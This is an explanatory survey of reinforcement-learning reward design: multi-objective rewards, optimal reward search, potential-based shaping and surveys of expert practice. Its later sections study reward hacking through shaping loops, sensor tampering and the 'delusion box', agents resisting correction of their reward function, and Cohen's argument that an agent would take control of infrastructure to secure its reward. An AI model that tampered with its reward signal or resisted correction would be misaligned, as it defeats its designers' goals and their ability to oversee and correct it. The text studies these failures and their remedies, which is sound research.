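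In a supplement to the paper, Skalse and Abate sketch a way for the agent to learn for itself whether it can return to the start. While learning its main task, it also learns a second value function for returning to the start, with a reward of 1 for arriving. It then multiplies its main reward by a function of that value, which is zero wherever there is no way back. They leave testing to later work. The agent would still maximise a sum of scalar rewards, so modal tasks are a problem for rewards fixed in advance rather than for scalar rewards in general.

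### Several objectives

Suppose a robot supplies two clinics. Each day it can take 10 crates to clinic A, 10 to clinic B, or 4 to each. The designer cares about whichever clinic gets less, so on a given day, splitting the delivery scores 4 and the other choices score 0. No weighted sum of the two deliveries favours splitting. For any weights that add up to 1, one of the single-clinic trips is worth at least 5, while splitting is worth 4.

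But a robot that picks a clinic by coin flip delivers an average of 5 crates a day to each. Whether this is better than splitting depends on when the designer applies the utility function, which here takes the smaller of the two amounts:

| Policy | Average first, then take the smaller | Take the smaller each day, then average |
|---|---|---|
| Always clinic A | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip between A and B | 5 | 0 |
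| Split every day | 4 | 4 |

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, recommend averaging first when the designer cares about the average over many runs, and applying utility first when each run matters. The coin flip is better if the clinics can store supplies for weeks, but splitting is better if the supplies spoil overnight.

Only the second method gives an expected utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. A single reward can express it if the state records how much each clinic has received that day, because the reward for each delivery can then be the change in the smaller amount. The first method ranks the coin flip between the two trips above either trip, which violates the independence axiom, so no reward can match the designer's ranking.

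Skalse and Abate prove that if any Markov reward reproduces a ranking of policies based on several expected totals, then a weighted sum of the original rewards does too. Reproducing the ranking means matching the order of all policies, not just the best one. Except in degenerate cases, no Markov reward can therefore reproduce the rankings given by maximising the worst total, counting how many totals reach a threshold, lexicographic priorities or constraints. The result resembles a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about combining the preferences of a group's members into a weighted sum.

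### One number or several

In a passage of "Reward is enough" quoted by Vamplew and colleagues, Silver, Sutton and their co-authors say that a scalar reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives", as well as attitudes to risk. They treat multi-objective learning as a set of special cases and argue that a solution to the general problem of maximising one cumulative reward would cover those too. Vamplew and colleagues reply that the single reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with one entry, so a method that works for lists also works for single rewards.

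A problem with a separate reward for each objective can be more general than one with a single reward if the designer wants to average each objective's total before applying a utility function, or hasn't yet decided how to weigh the objectives. But once the designer has a utility for every outcome, adding a running total for each objective to the state turns the problem into an ordinary one with a single reward.

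The second situation is common. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a mining company that could assign most of its workers to risky exploration but might then fail to deliver on its contracts. The managers know the contractual penalty but not how much a breach would damage the company's reputation. The researchers propose training policies for many estimates of that damage at once and letting the managers choose after seeing what each policy does. An agent that receives only a combined score can't adapt this way, because it never observes the separate quantities.

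Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology that animals have many separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and avoiding pain, and that no single signal in the brain combines them. Food, for example, is worth more to a hungry animal. This is weaker evidence, because a single reward function can also give more reward for food when the animal is hungry, if the state includes hunger.

Their last argument is about safety. Silver and his colleagues describe an agent that earns 1 for each round pebble it collects and might learn to persuade people to help or even build a pebble-collecting corporation. Vamplew and colleagues compare this to the thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. Separate objectives wouldn't help if the designer left out an important one, but they make the agent's trade-offs easier to see. For example, if a parrot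 gets loose in an automated factory, the system could detect that it has never weighed animal safety against production and ask a person what to do. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that such oversight might fail with a superhuman system, which could deceive its supervisors.

### Values with no common measure

All of these methods assume that the designer can eventually rank any two outcomes, as the completeness axiom requires. Abel and colleagues question this assumption in *Three Dogmas*, citing the philosopher Ruth Chang's point that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length or mass. The same may be true of happiness and justice, or of a walk on the beach and breakfast.

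Suppose someone can't say whether the walk or the breakfast is better. If the two were exactly equal in value, making the walk slightly nicer would make it the better option, but often the person still can't choose. A single number for each option can't represent this, because if both are worth 7, an improvement of 0.1 makes the walk better.

One reply is that an agent has to act, so it needs a way to choose even when the designer has no preference. If the designer's ranking has gaps, a reward can respect every comparison the designer did make and fill in the rest arbitrarily. The agent then acts acceptably by the designer's standards, but the reward doesn't show which comparisons the designer made and which are arbitrary. If it ranks justice slightly above happiness, nothing in the reward shows whether that reflects a principle or a rounding choice, and an agent may give up a great deal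 to follow the ranking.

Another option is to leave some outcomes unranked. The economist Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without the completeness axiom in 1962, and methods that learn several policies at once can give a designer options without ranking them. Someone still has to choose, but they can first see what each policy would do. Abel and colleagues ask researchers to know what the five axioms exclude and to consider other ways of describing goals, including constraints, logical formulas and open-ended goals, though they don't propose giving up rewards.

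## Reward as a designer's tool for teaching behaviour

All of these arguments treat a reward as a statement of what the designer wants, but it doesn't have to be one if the designer has a separate way to measure success. The designer can then choose whichever reward makes the agent succeed, even if it is given for things the designer doesn't care about. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner similarly describes reward as something that shapes a network during training, not as the network's goal.

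If a reward can express the designer's measure of success, an agent that always finds the best policy does best with that reward. Real agents learn slowly, plan only a few steps ahead or see only part of the state, so they may do better by the designer's measure with a different reward.

### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this idea into a search problem. They were interested in why animals find play and exploration rewarding when evolution favours only reproductive success, so they call the designer's measure fitness, F. Given a learning agent, a set of candidate rewards and a range of environments, the optimal reward is

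r* = the reward r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the agent's whole history of learning and acting with reward r in a randomly chosen environment. F can be any function of that history, including one that no Markov reward can express. The optimal reward also depends on the agent, so it can differ between two learning algorithms in the same environments.

In their first experiment, a simulated animal lives for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by 1 for each step on which it isn't hungry. Eating removes hunger for one step but works only if the animal isn't thirsty, and after a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. The corners differ from one life to the next, so the animal has to learn a route by Q-learning. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards that depended only on hunger and thirst, and this one produced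 the highest fitness:

| Animal's condition | Fitness per step | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

Water adds nothing to fitness by itself, but this reward includes a penalty of 0.04 for being thirsty while hungry. Every reward that outperformed the best thirst-ignoring reward also penalised thirst in this way, and fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04. When the reward for not being thirsty was too high, the animal drank so much that it ate too rarely. A perfect planner rewarded only for eating would also drink, since it can't eat otherwise. The penalty helps a slow learner, which would otherwise have to learn the value of water from meals that come many steps later.

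Two rewards that rank all policies identically can differ in how useful they are for teaching. A positive reward for steps without hunger and 0 for all others gave very poor results. Subtracting a constant from both numbers doesn't change the ranking, because the task never ends, but rewards lowered in this way gave better results. Singh and colleagues suggest that negative rewards encourage exploration. The animal's value estimates start close to zero, so an action that has brought a negative reward looks worse than one it hasn't tried.

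In a second experiment, the animal had to open boxes to get food, and the boxes stayed empty for the first half of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave −0.01 for a hungry step with one box half-open and −0.05 for most other hungry steps. Animals with this reward function learned to open boxes before they held any food, so they could feed efficiently as soon as food appeared.

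### Compensating for an agent's limits

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, applied the idea to artificial agents. In one of their experiments, a simulated bird looks for a worm at the ends of three dead-end corridors. When it eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other corridors. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird can plan far ahead, but it sees the worm only when both are on the same square, and it doesn't remember which corridors it has checked.

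The researchers searched for the best combination of a reward for eating and a bonus for actions the bird hadn't taken recently:

reward = 0.147 × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action on the same square. Repeating an action immediately earns no bonus, while returning to one after ten steps earns about 0.89. The table compares this reward with the designer's own:

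| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Bird with the designer's reward, 1 per worm | 0.0000086 | 2 |
| Bird that moves at random | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Bird with the best reward found | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Agent that keeps track of where it has looked | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

A bird given the designer's own reward does far worse than one given no reward at all. A new worm never appears where the bird has just eaten, so a bird that goes back and waits there will never find one. The bonus keeps the bird moving between corridors.

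When Sorg and colleagues let the bird see the worm but limited how far ahead it could plan, the bonus helped most at intermediate planning depths. In some cases it helped at least as much as planning two steps further. Once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach a worm from anywhere, the bonus no longer helped. The researchers conjecture that an agent without limits never gains from a reward other than the designer's.

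If so, a reward that suits a limited agent may be wrong for a more capable one. The bird's reward is mostly the bonus, and a bird with a better memory might earn more by touring the corridors than by eating.

Finding a good reward also takes a lot of computation, since the designer has to run the agent through many lives for each candidate. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, proposed adjusting the reward gradually during the agent's lifetime, using its experience. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) develops rewards that change along with the learner's policy. In one simple case, the learner considers only immediate reward and starts by choosing at random. The designer penalises the worst action until the learner drops it, then penalises the two worst, and so on. In the bottom right corner of the 4×3 grid, the learner would first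 drop moving up into the bad exit, then moving right, then moving down, until only the best move, left, remained. The learner never has to look ahead with this method, but the designer has to know how good each action is.

### Bonuses that backfire

Designers more often add bonuses by hand to guide the agent towards a distant goal, a practice known as reward shaping. Suppose an agent starts two steps from a goal. Each step closer earns 1, each step back earns 0, and arriving earns 10 and ends the episode. Going straight to the goal is worth 1 + 10γ. The agent can also step forward and back forever, earning 1 on every second step:

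1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²)

| γ | Going straight to the goal | Cycling forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 0.95 | 10.5 | 10.3 |
| 0.99 | 10.9 | 50.3 |

The bonus works only when γ is below about 0.951. Above that, the agent's best policy is never to arrive, even though a higher γ usually helps an agent reach distant goals. Increasing the reward for arrival only raises this threshold. Arrival has to earn about 50 to be worthwhile at γ = 0.99, and about 500 at γ = 0.999.

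Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) ran into this problem with a simulated bicycle in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Their agent first had to learn to balance, and its only signal was a penalty for falling over, as Randløv (1998) describes in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"). At each step it chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to lean, and it fell about 500 times before it learned to stay upright.

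Riding to a goal was harder, so the researchers added a reward for driving towards it but no penalty for driving away. The bicycle circled near its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and received the reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal. "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function", they wrote, as quoted in Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016). About twenty years later, agents with newer learning algorithms steered a simulated bicycle to a target without any shaping.

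Penalizing every step doesn't necessarily stop an agent from looping. In Klassen's simplified version of the bicycle task, each step carries a penalty of 1, each step in the right direction earns a bonus of 3, and reaching the goal earns 100. A step forward and a step back still produce a net gain of 1, so without discounting, repeating the pair enough times earns more than any reward for reaching the goal. People who praise each sign of progress can cause the same kind of loop, and so can scores for individual steps of a language model's reasoning.

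### Potential-based shaping

The obvious repair is to take the bonus back when the agent retreats. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper that Klassen's slides present, worked out how to do this in general. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any guess at how promising the state is. A move from s to s′ then earns a bonus, F, on top of the ordinary reward:

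F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole trajectory, the discounted bonuses are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next bracket. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first of these terms shrinks to zero as T grows, so the total is −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. This is true on every trajectory, so it is also true on average:

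V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s), for every policy

V′ is the value with the bonus and V is the value without it. The bonus lowers every policy's value in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so it preserves the ranking of all policies, not just which one is best. It also lowers every action value in s by Φ(s), so the advantages do not change.

In the cycling example, let the potential be minus the number of steps to the goal. At γ = 0.99, the bonuses are:

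| Move | Bonus |
|---|---|
| From two steps away to one | 0.99 × (−1) + 2 = 1.01 |
| From one step away back to two | 0.99 × (−2) + 1 = −0.98 |
| From one step away to the goal | 0.99 × 0 + 1 = 1 |

Going straight to the goal earns bonuses of 1.01 + 0.99 × 1 = 2. Cycling forever earns 1.01 − 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.0398 per lap, and the discounted total over all laps is also 2. With a reward of 10 for arrival, going straight is worth 11.9 and cycling is worth 2. The difference is 9.9, the same as it would be without the bonuses.

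The guarantee holds only if the bonus uses the same γ as the agent's return. If episodes can end, every end state should also have a potential of zero, because otherwise the leftover term depends on where the agent finishes. In the 4×3 grid, giving the bad exit a potential of 3 and the good exit 0 would make the bad exit worth −1 + 3 = 2, more than the good one. When there is no discounting, Klassen also requires that every policy eventually reach the end. The original result assumes that potentials stay fixed over time, but according to *Reward Shaping*, a chapter of online notes, Devlin and Kudenko extended it in 2012 to potentials that change. The notes trace related transformations back to work by Porteus in 1975.

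Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus not of this form can make the wrong policy best in some environment. Suppose two routes lead from A to B, and a bonus adds 5 along the first and 3 along the second. If the ordinary rewards favour the second route by 1, the bonus reverses the choice. Without discounting, a bonus can avoid such reversals in every environment only if it adds the same total along every route between any two given states, which makes it a difference in potentials. A designer who knows the environment may be able to use other bonuses safely. For example, the simple bonus of 1 per step closer isn't potential-based, but it did no harm at γ = 0.9.

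The guarantee holds even if the potential is a poor guess, but the speed of learning depends on how good the guess is. Klassen suggests approximating the value of each state under the best policy. One task in the original paper is a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and a move succeeds 80% of the time. A natural estimate is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, so a square eight moves away has a potential of −10. For a task with several flags to collect in order, the researchers added the flags collected so far to the state and used a potential that rises with each one.

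If the potential equals the optimal value exactly, the expected reward for each action, including the bonus, is

E[r + γV(s′)] − V(s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

This is the advantage, so an agent that considered only the next reward would choose correctly. In the 4×3 grid, the expert who entered the squares' values as rewards could safely have entered them as potentials. But only someone who has already solved the task would know the exact values.

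Shaping also helps a planner that looks only d steps ahead, because the leftover term, γᵈΦ(s_d), favours plans that end in promising states. For a Q-learner, the bonuses affect learning in the same way as adding Φ(s) to its initial value estimates, which is one place Sutton and Barto advise designers to put such knowledge.

Sorg and colleagues point out that work on shaping mostly aims to reach the same final behaviour sooner. In their example, a bird looking for worms does best if it never stops exploring, because it can't remember where it has looked. A potential-based bonus can't make that behaviour optimal if it wasn't already, but their method can choose any reward that leads the bird to eat more worms.

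### How experts design rewards

In practice, few designers use either method. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) reports that most successful robot learning has relied on direct bonuses that lack the guarantee, and that studies showing faster learning with potentials have typically used grids or other simple systems. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts, and 92% said they had designed their most recent reward by trial and error.

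A reward tuned this way may suit only the learner it was tuned on. To test this, Booth and colleagues tried 5,196 rewards in a version of the food-and-water grid with 200-step episodes. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each reward and counted the steps without hunger. Rankings of the rewards at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1. Changing the learning rate instead gave a correlation of 0.11.

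Some of this disagreement may be noise, since ten agents per reward is a small sample, but the differences remained when the researchers retrained the most extreme cases a thousand times. One reward scored about 5,000 to 20,000 at γ = 0.99 and about 87,000 to 102,000 at γ = 0.8. In a smaller comparison of algorithms, another reward averaged about 232,000 with DDQN and 107 with A2C.

They also gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly graduate students, an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. All the available algorithms could learn from a plain reward of 1 for each step without hunger, but 97% of the participants shaped their rewards. For 53% of the participants, the final reward made the wrong policy optimal in at least one layout of the grid. The share of valid rewards was 83% when food and water were in neighbouring corners and 47%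 when they were in opposite corners.

One participant chose these rewards:

| Condition | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | −0.35 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 |

The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 at nearly every step, even though their order looks sensible. Singh and colleagues' best reward is negative in both hungry conditions, so waiting at the water is never worthwhile. Another participant's reward gave 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty. It was valid when food and water were close together but not when they were nine steps apart. At that distance, a drink lasts the whole walk to the food only 39% of the time (0.9⁹), so the agent can expect more reward by staying at the water.

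Booth and colleagues attribute most of these errors to how participants thought about reward. While working, 83% of participants scored each condition by how good it seemed, and only 30% mentioned how rewards would add up over time.

Overfitting was common too. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easier layouts, 15 had tried another reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant had tried a reward that scored about 138,000 with DDQN but submitted one that scored about 1,000. The test used standard settings instead of the participants' own, so it shows that the rewards transferred badly, but they may still have suited the participants' own agents.

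Other rewards transfer better. Sorg and colleagues tuned a reward in a grid with a dark room where the agent's location sensor failed, then used it unchanged in a grid with a strong fan. With this reward, the agent ate 0.078 worms per step in the second grid, compared with 0.081 with a reward tuned to that grid and 0.034 with the designer's own reward. The transferred reward penalised the agent for entering places where its predictions were unreliable, which was useful in both grids. The learning algorithm was also the same in both grids, whereas Booth and colleagues varied it.

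Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to specify the task and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. A designer can then change the second reward freely and judge the results by the first. Even Sutton and Barto, who want rewards to specify only what the agent should achieve, add an exploration bonus to the reward of one of their textbook agents. Automated methods usually find a reward first and then hold it fixed while tuning everything else. Booth and colleagues suspect that tuning both together would be better.

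Keeping two rewards doesn't help if the first one is wrong. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) addresses that problem by considering the limits of the designer rather than those of the agent, which Singh and colleagues consider. It treats the reward the designer wrote as evidence of what they wanted, assuming that it leads to roughly the right behaviour by their true standard. The agent can then allow for mistakes in the reward instead of following it literally. Many of the rewards written by Booth and colleagues' participants were right in one layout and wrong in another, which Booth and colleagues regard as support for this approach.

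## Agents that compute utility from their own picture of the world

Even when a designer adjusts the reward to suit a limited learner, the agent still maximises whatever number it receives. A capable planner may work out how to raise that number without doing the task, for example by interfering with the equipment that computes it. Daniel Dewey objected to reinforcement learning on these grounds in *Learning What to Value* (2011). He argued that in the real world it can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected rewards, and that people have other goals. The alternative is an agent that predicts the consequences of its plans and scores those predictions itself. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* also assumes that a future advanced AI would have a utility function over states of affairs instead of a reward to maximise.

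### Two objectives

Both agents have a model that gives the probability of each course of events, w, under each plan. A reward planner chooses the plan with the highest

Σ P(w | plan) × (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)

where each r is a number that arrives at the agent's reward input. A utility planner chooses the plan with the highest

Σ P(w | plan) × U(w)

where U is a function that the agent holds now. As in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, U scores whole outcomes, and no number has to arrive from outside.

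Suppose an agent looks after a greenhouse for ten days. A soil sensor sends a reward of 1 each day it reads "wet". Watering works 80% of the time, and the soil dries out by the next day. The agent can also spend the first day moving the sensor into a bucket of water, which gives no reward that day but fixes the reading at "wet" from then on. The utility planner's U is the number of days the soil is wet.

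| Plan | Expected reward | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Water every day | 8 | 8 |
| Move the sensor, then water | 9 | 7.2 |
| Move the sensor, then do nothing | 9 | 0 |

Both planners make the same predictions, and both could move the sensor. The reward planner gains 1 by doing so and then has no reason to water anything. The utility planner would lose 0.8 wet days, so it does not move the sensor.

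### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) models this kind of interference as a "delusion box". At each step, the agent can send the box a small program that rewrites the agent's observations before the agent receives them.

Let P be the agent's probability that such a box exists, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Rewards run from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least P × 1 per step, because the agent can set its reward to the maximum. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1. The agent will therefore use the box once

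P > 1/(2 − r̄)

An agent that expects an average of 0.5 from honest work switches to the box by the time it is 67% sure that the box works, and one that expects 0.9 switches by the time it is 91% sure. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become that confident.

They found the same weakness in two agents that have no reward input. One aims to make certain observations, and the other tries to predict its observations correctly. The box can give the first agent the observations it wants and the second a sequence simple enough to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge of its environment avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing new from observations it has written itself. A utility function that depends only on observations therefore doesn't prevent the problem. In the greenhouse, "days on which the sensor reads wet" is as easy to fake as the reward.

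Ring and Orseau also considered environments that can alter the agent's code. A reward planner with a delusion box already receives the maximum reward, and it can lose that reward only if the program that keeps the box running is changed. In a simplified case, its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to survive.

### Utility computed from a learned model

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed computing utility in two steps. The agent first finds the program q that best explains its history h of actions and observations, with a preference for short programs. It then scores the events inside that program:

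u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

Here z is a possible history of the program's internal states, including things the agent has not observed. Hibbard compares this to his confidence that his dogs are resting in the kitchen, although he can't see or hear them. He cares about the dogs in his mental model, not about the sight of them.

In one of his two examples, the environment contains a bit that keeps its value for four steps and is then redrawn at random. The agent guesses the next value and has a utility of 1 whenever it is right. It can watch the bit, or replace what it sees with a value of its own choosing. If it watches, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. If it fakes its observations, it has to guess blindly, and the average falls to 0.5. If the utility function instead compared the guess with the *observed* value, faking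 would be the better choice, since the agent could always show itself the value it had guessed and score 1.

An agent like this wants accurate observations because it needs them to act well. In a deterministic world, it loses that motive once it has an accurate model, because further observations add nothing. It would still gain nothing from deceiving itself, but it wouldn't sacrifice anything to keep observing. Hibbard acknowledges that he argues from two examples and has no proof for a broad class of agents.

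He does prove that an agent of this general type will not rewrite its own utility function if it makes only changes that are strict improvements and nothing in the environment can access its program. This is because the agent judges the rewrite by its current function. A greenhouse agent that considered replacing its U with "always 10" would predict ten days of neglected plants and give that plan a 0.

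### Judging plans by the current reward function

An agent with a reward function can use the same principle if it can run the function on imagined futures. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on self-modifying programs. Let θₜ be the settings of the reward function at step t, and let k be the present step. A standard agent maximises the expected value of

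Σ R(sₜ; θₜ)

so it can gain by changing the settings. The alternative is to maximise

Σ R(sₜ; θₖ)

in which today's settings score every future state.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds and no rocks, but the initial reward function favours rocks. A user corrects the function if the agent passes by, and the agent can also flip the function's settings by stepping on certain tiles.

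| Agent | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Maximises the rewards it will receive | Sets the reward for both objects to +1 and collects everything |
| Uses the current function, and takes into account that a new function would change its later actions | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Uses the current function, and plans as if it would keep that function | Does not avoid the user or touch the tiles, and ends up collecting diamonds |

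With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, the standard agent receives a reward of 3 per step, while the designer intended 1 − 2 = −1.

An agent that judges plans by its current reward function has no incentive to adopt one that gives higher rewards, but it can have an incentive to resist correction. An agent that ignores future changes to its reward function when it plans has no incentive to resist correction. However, it also won't protect the function from accidents, and it may do work that it later undoes, such as hauling rocks into the goal area and then hauling them out after its reward function is updated.

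These results assume, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read the reward function, the agent might change the function to convince them that it will cooperate.

False inputs can also make the current reward function give the wrong reward. In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. As their main remedy, Everitt and colleagues adopt Hibbard's idea of applying the reward function to the agent's beliefs instead of its observations. This works only if the function interprets those beliefs correctly.

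### An agent that must infer its goal

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent can't query the reward function, so it has to infer what causes the rewards it sees. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that such an agent can never rule out that its goal is the reward signal itself. In the greenhouse, "reward comes from wet soil" and "reward comes from the sensor's output" fit the rewards on every ordinary day equally well. The agent can test which is right by moving the sensor, and the result will favour the second explanation, because the agent always receives whatever number the sensor sends.

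The experiment can be worth trying even if it will probably fail. Suppose ordinary work earns 0.8 per step and a captured signal would earn 1. An attempt that takes one step loses 0.8 if the signal hypothesis is wrong and gains 0.2 on every remaining step if it is right. With 10,000 steps left, the possible gain is 2,000, so the attempt is worthwhile if the agent thinks the hypothesis has a 0.04% chance of being right. With two steps left, that chance has to be 67%.

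In a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen lists the argument's six assumptions and discusses how each might fail:

| Assumption about the agent | Where it might fail |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do | An agent that never thinks about where reward comes from |
| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | A very pessimistic agent, or one kept close to imitating people |
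| It has no strong bias against the signal hypothesis | A chess program that has only ever seen chessboards |
| It can test the hypothesis cheaply | An agent that cares only about the near future |
| It can probably do anything that we have no theoretical reason to rule out | An agent sealed in a room with its operator |
| It can beat weaker agents in any contest that it is possible to win | An agent that is not much more capable than people |

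Cohen concludes that if all six assumptions hold for an agent, it would cause everyone to die, because to secure its reward permanently it would have to take control of the infrastructure that people could use to stop it.

Critics of the first assumption reply that an agent can earn a lot of reward without aiming at it. A chess program, for example, can do so by aiming to win. Cohen responds with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, with fifty attempts at each. To do well, the agent has to find out what raises its score in each game and then do that. This is a good argument about agents that must learn new goals quickly. But a player can work out what counts as success in each game without wanting to tamper with the scoreboard, and what trained networks pursue is an empirical question.

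Cohen also rejects Everitt and colleagues' approach. He says that their remedy for false inputs requires a known environment, and that nobody can write a perfect model of the world by hand. This objection seems too strong, because their agent can learn its model. But the designer still has to write a utility function that works on the model the agent learns, which nobody designed.

### When the two objectives are equivalent

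In *Utility versus Reward function*, Stuart Armstrong finds that maximising reward and maximising utility often produce the same behaviour. His reward functions may depend on the whole history of actions and observations, and his utility functions score complete worlds, including parts the agent never sees.

If the agent acts for a fixed number of steps, he can convert either function into the other. To turn rewards into a utility function, he gives each world the sum of the rewards along the agent's history in it. To turn a utility function into rewards, he picks any reference policy π and rewards each step with the change in expected utility, assuming that the agent follows π from then on:

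R(hₜ) = E[U | hₜ, π] − E[U | hₜ₋₁, π]

As in Bowling and colleagues' construction, the expected total differs from the expected utility only by a constant, so both lead to the same choices.

If the reference policy in the greenhouse is to water every day, its expected utility is 8. If the first watering works, this rises to 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2, so the reward is 0.2. If it fails, the expected utility falls to 7.2, so the reward is −0.8. Moving the sensor also earns −0.8. The three plans have expected total rewards of 0, −0.8 and −8, which are the utilities in the first table minus 8.

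A reward function can therefore keep the agent away from the sensor, but the agent has to compute the reward from its own history, which includes whether it moved the sensor. A device that only measures moisture can't supply that reward. Scoring predictions with a fixed function that takes tampering into account protects the greenhouse, whether we call that function a reward or a utility.

The equivalence is weaker if the agent may act forever. Any bounded, discounted reward function still has a matching bounded utility function. Converting a utility function into a reward function requires utility to depend less and less on the distant future, and the resulting rewards may grow without limit.

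In Armstrong's counterexample, an agent has a utility of 1 if it takes action *a* forever and 0 if it ever takes action *b*. If the reference policy always takes *b*, the expected utility is always 0, so every reward is 0 and the agent has no reason to choose *a*. The choice of reference policy is part of the problem. If the reference policy always takes *a* instead, the first *b* gets a reward of −1, which gives the right preferences without discounting. But with a discount factor below 1, the penalty would have to grow without limit as the first *b* came later, so that a late *b* was as bad as an early one.

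Armstrong's proofs also assume that the agent calculates every probability exactly. He suggests giving real agents a utility function when the designer knows which outcomes are best, and rewards when the designer knows which next moves are best.

### General utilities for AIXI

AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reinforcement learning agent. It considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones and picks the actions with the highest expected return. No real computer could run it. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter replace the return with any continuous utility function over histories, meaning one where what happens after step n can change the utility by less and less as n grows.

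They prove that an optimal policy then exists, but without continuity there may be none. Suppose an agent gets a single reward of 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button at step t, with no discounting. Pressing at step 10 gives 0.9 and pressing at step 100 gives 0.99, so waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

Some of AIXI's hypotheses stop making predictions, so the probabilities of what comes next can add up to less than 1. General utilities also raise the question of what the missing probability means, which is easy to overlook when utility is a sum of rewards. Researchers often interpret it as the agent's chance of dying, in which case the designer has to assign a utility to histories that end early. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that it could equally represent ignorance, and they examine a pessimistic rule under which the agent assumes the worst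 possible continuation.

Whether the end of the interaction is treated as death or as ignorance can change what the agent does. In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1, while a risky one gives 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has weight 1/2ᵗ. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1. If the end is treated as death, always choosing the risky action is worth only 2/3. If it is treated as ignorance, the agent assumes the worst continuation, which still gives 1 per step because that is the smallest reward in this example. The risky policy is then worth 4/3, so the agent prefers it.

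This generalisation does not by itself prevent self-delusion, because it still allows the discounted return and many other utility functions that depend only on observations. Histories include actions, so a utility function could give low scores to histories in which the agent tampered with its inputs, but someone would have to specify what counts as tampering.

### Writing the function or learning it

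A utility function over the world has to refer to things in the agent's model, which doesn't exist yet when the designer writes the function. Hibbard gives the example "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". The agent must find things in its learned model that correspond to John Smith and to his health. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps looking.

A match between the reward function and the agent's model can also break when the model changes. Everitt and colleagues describe one model that represents 90% confidence in one state over another as (0.9, 0.1), and a second that represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switched models and the reward function still read the numbers in the old order, the agent would reverse its behaviour even though nothing in the world had changed.

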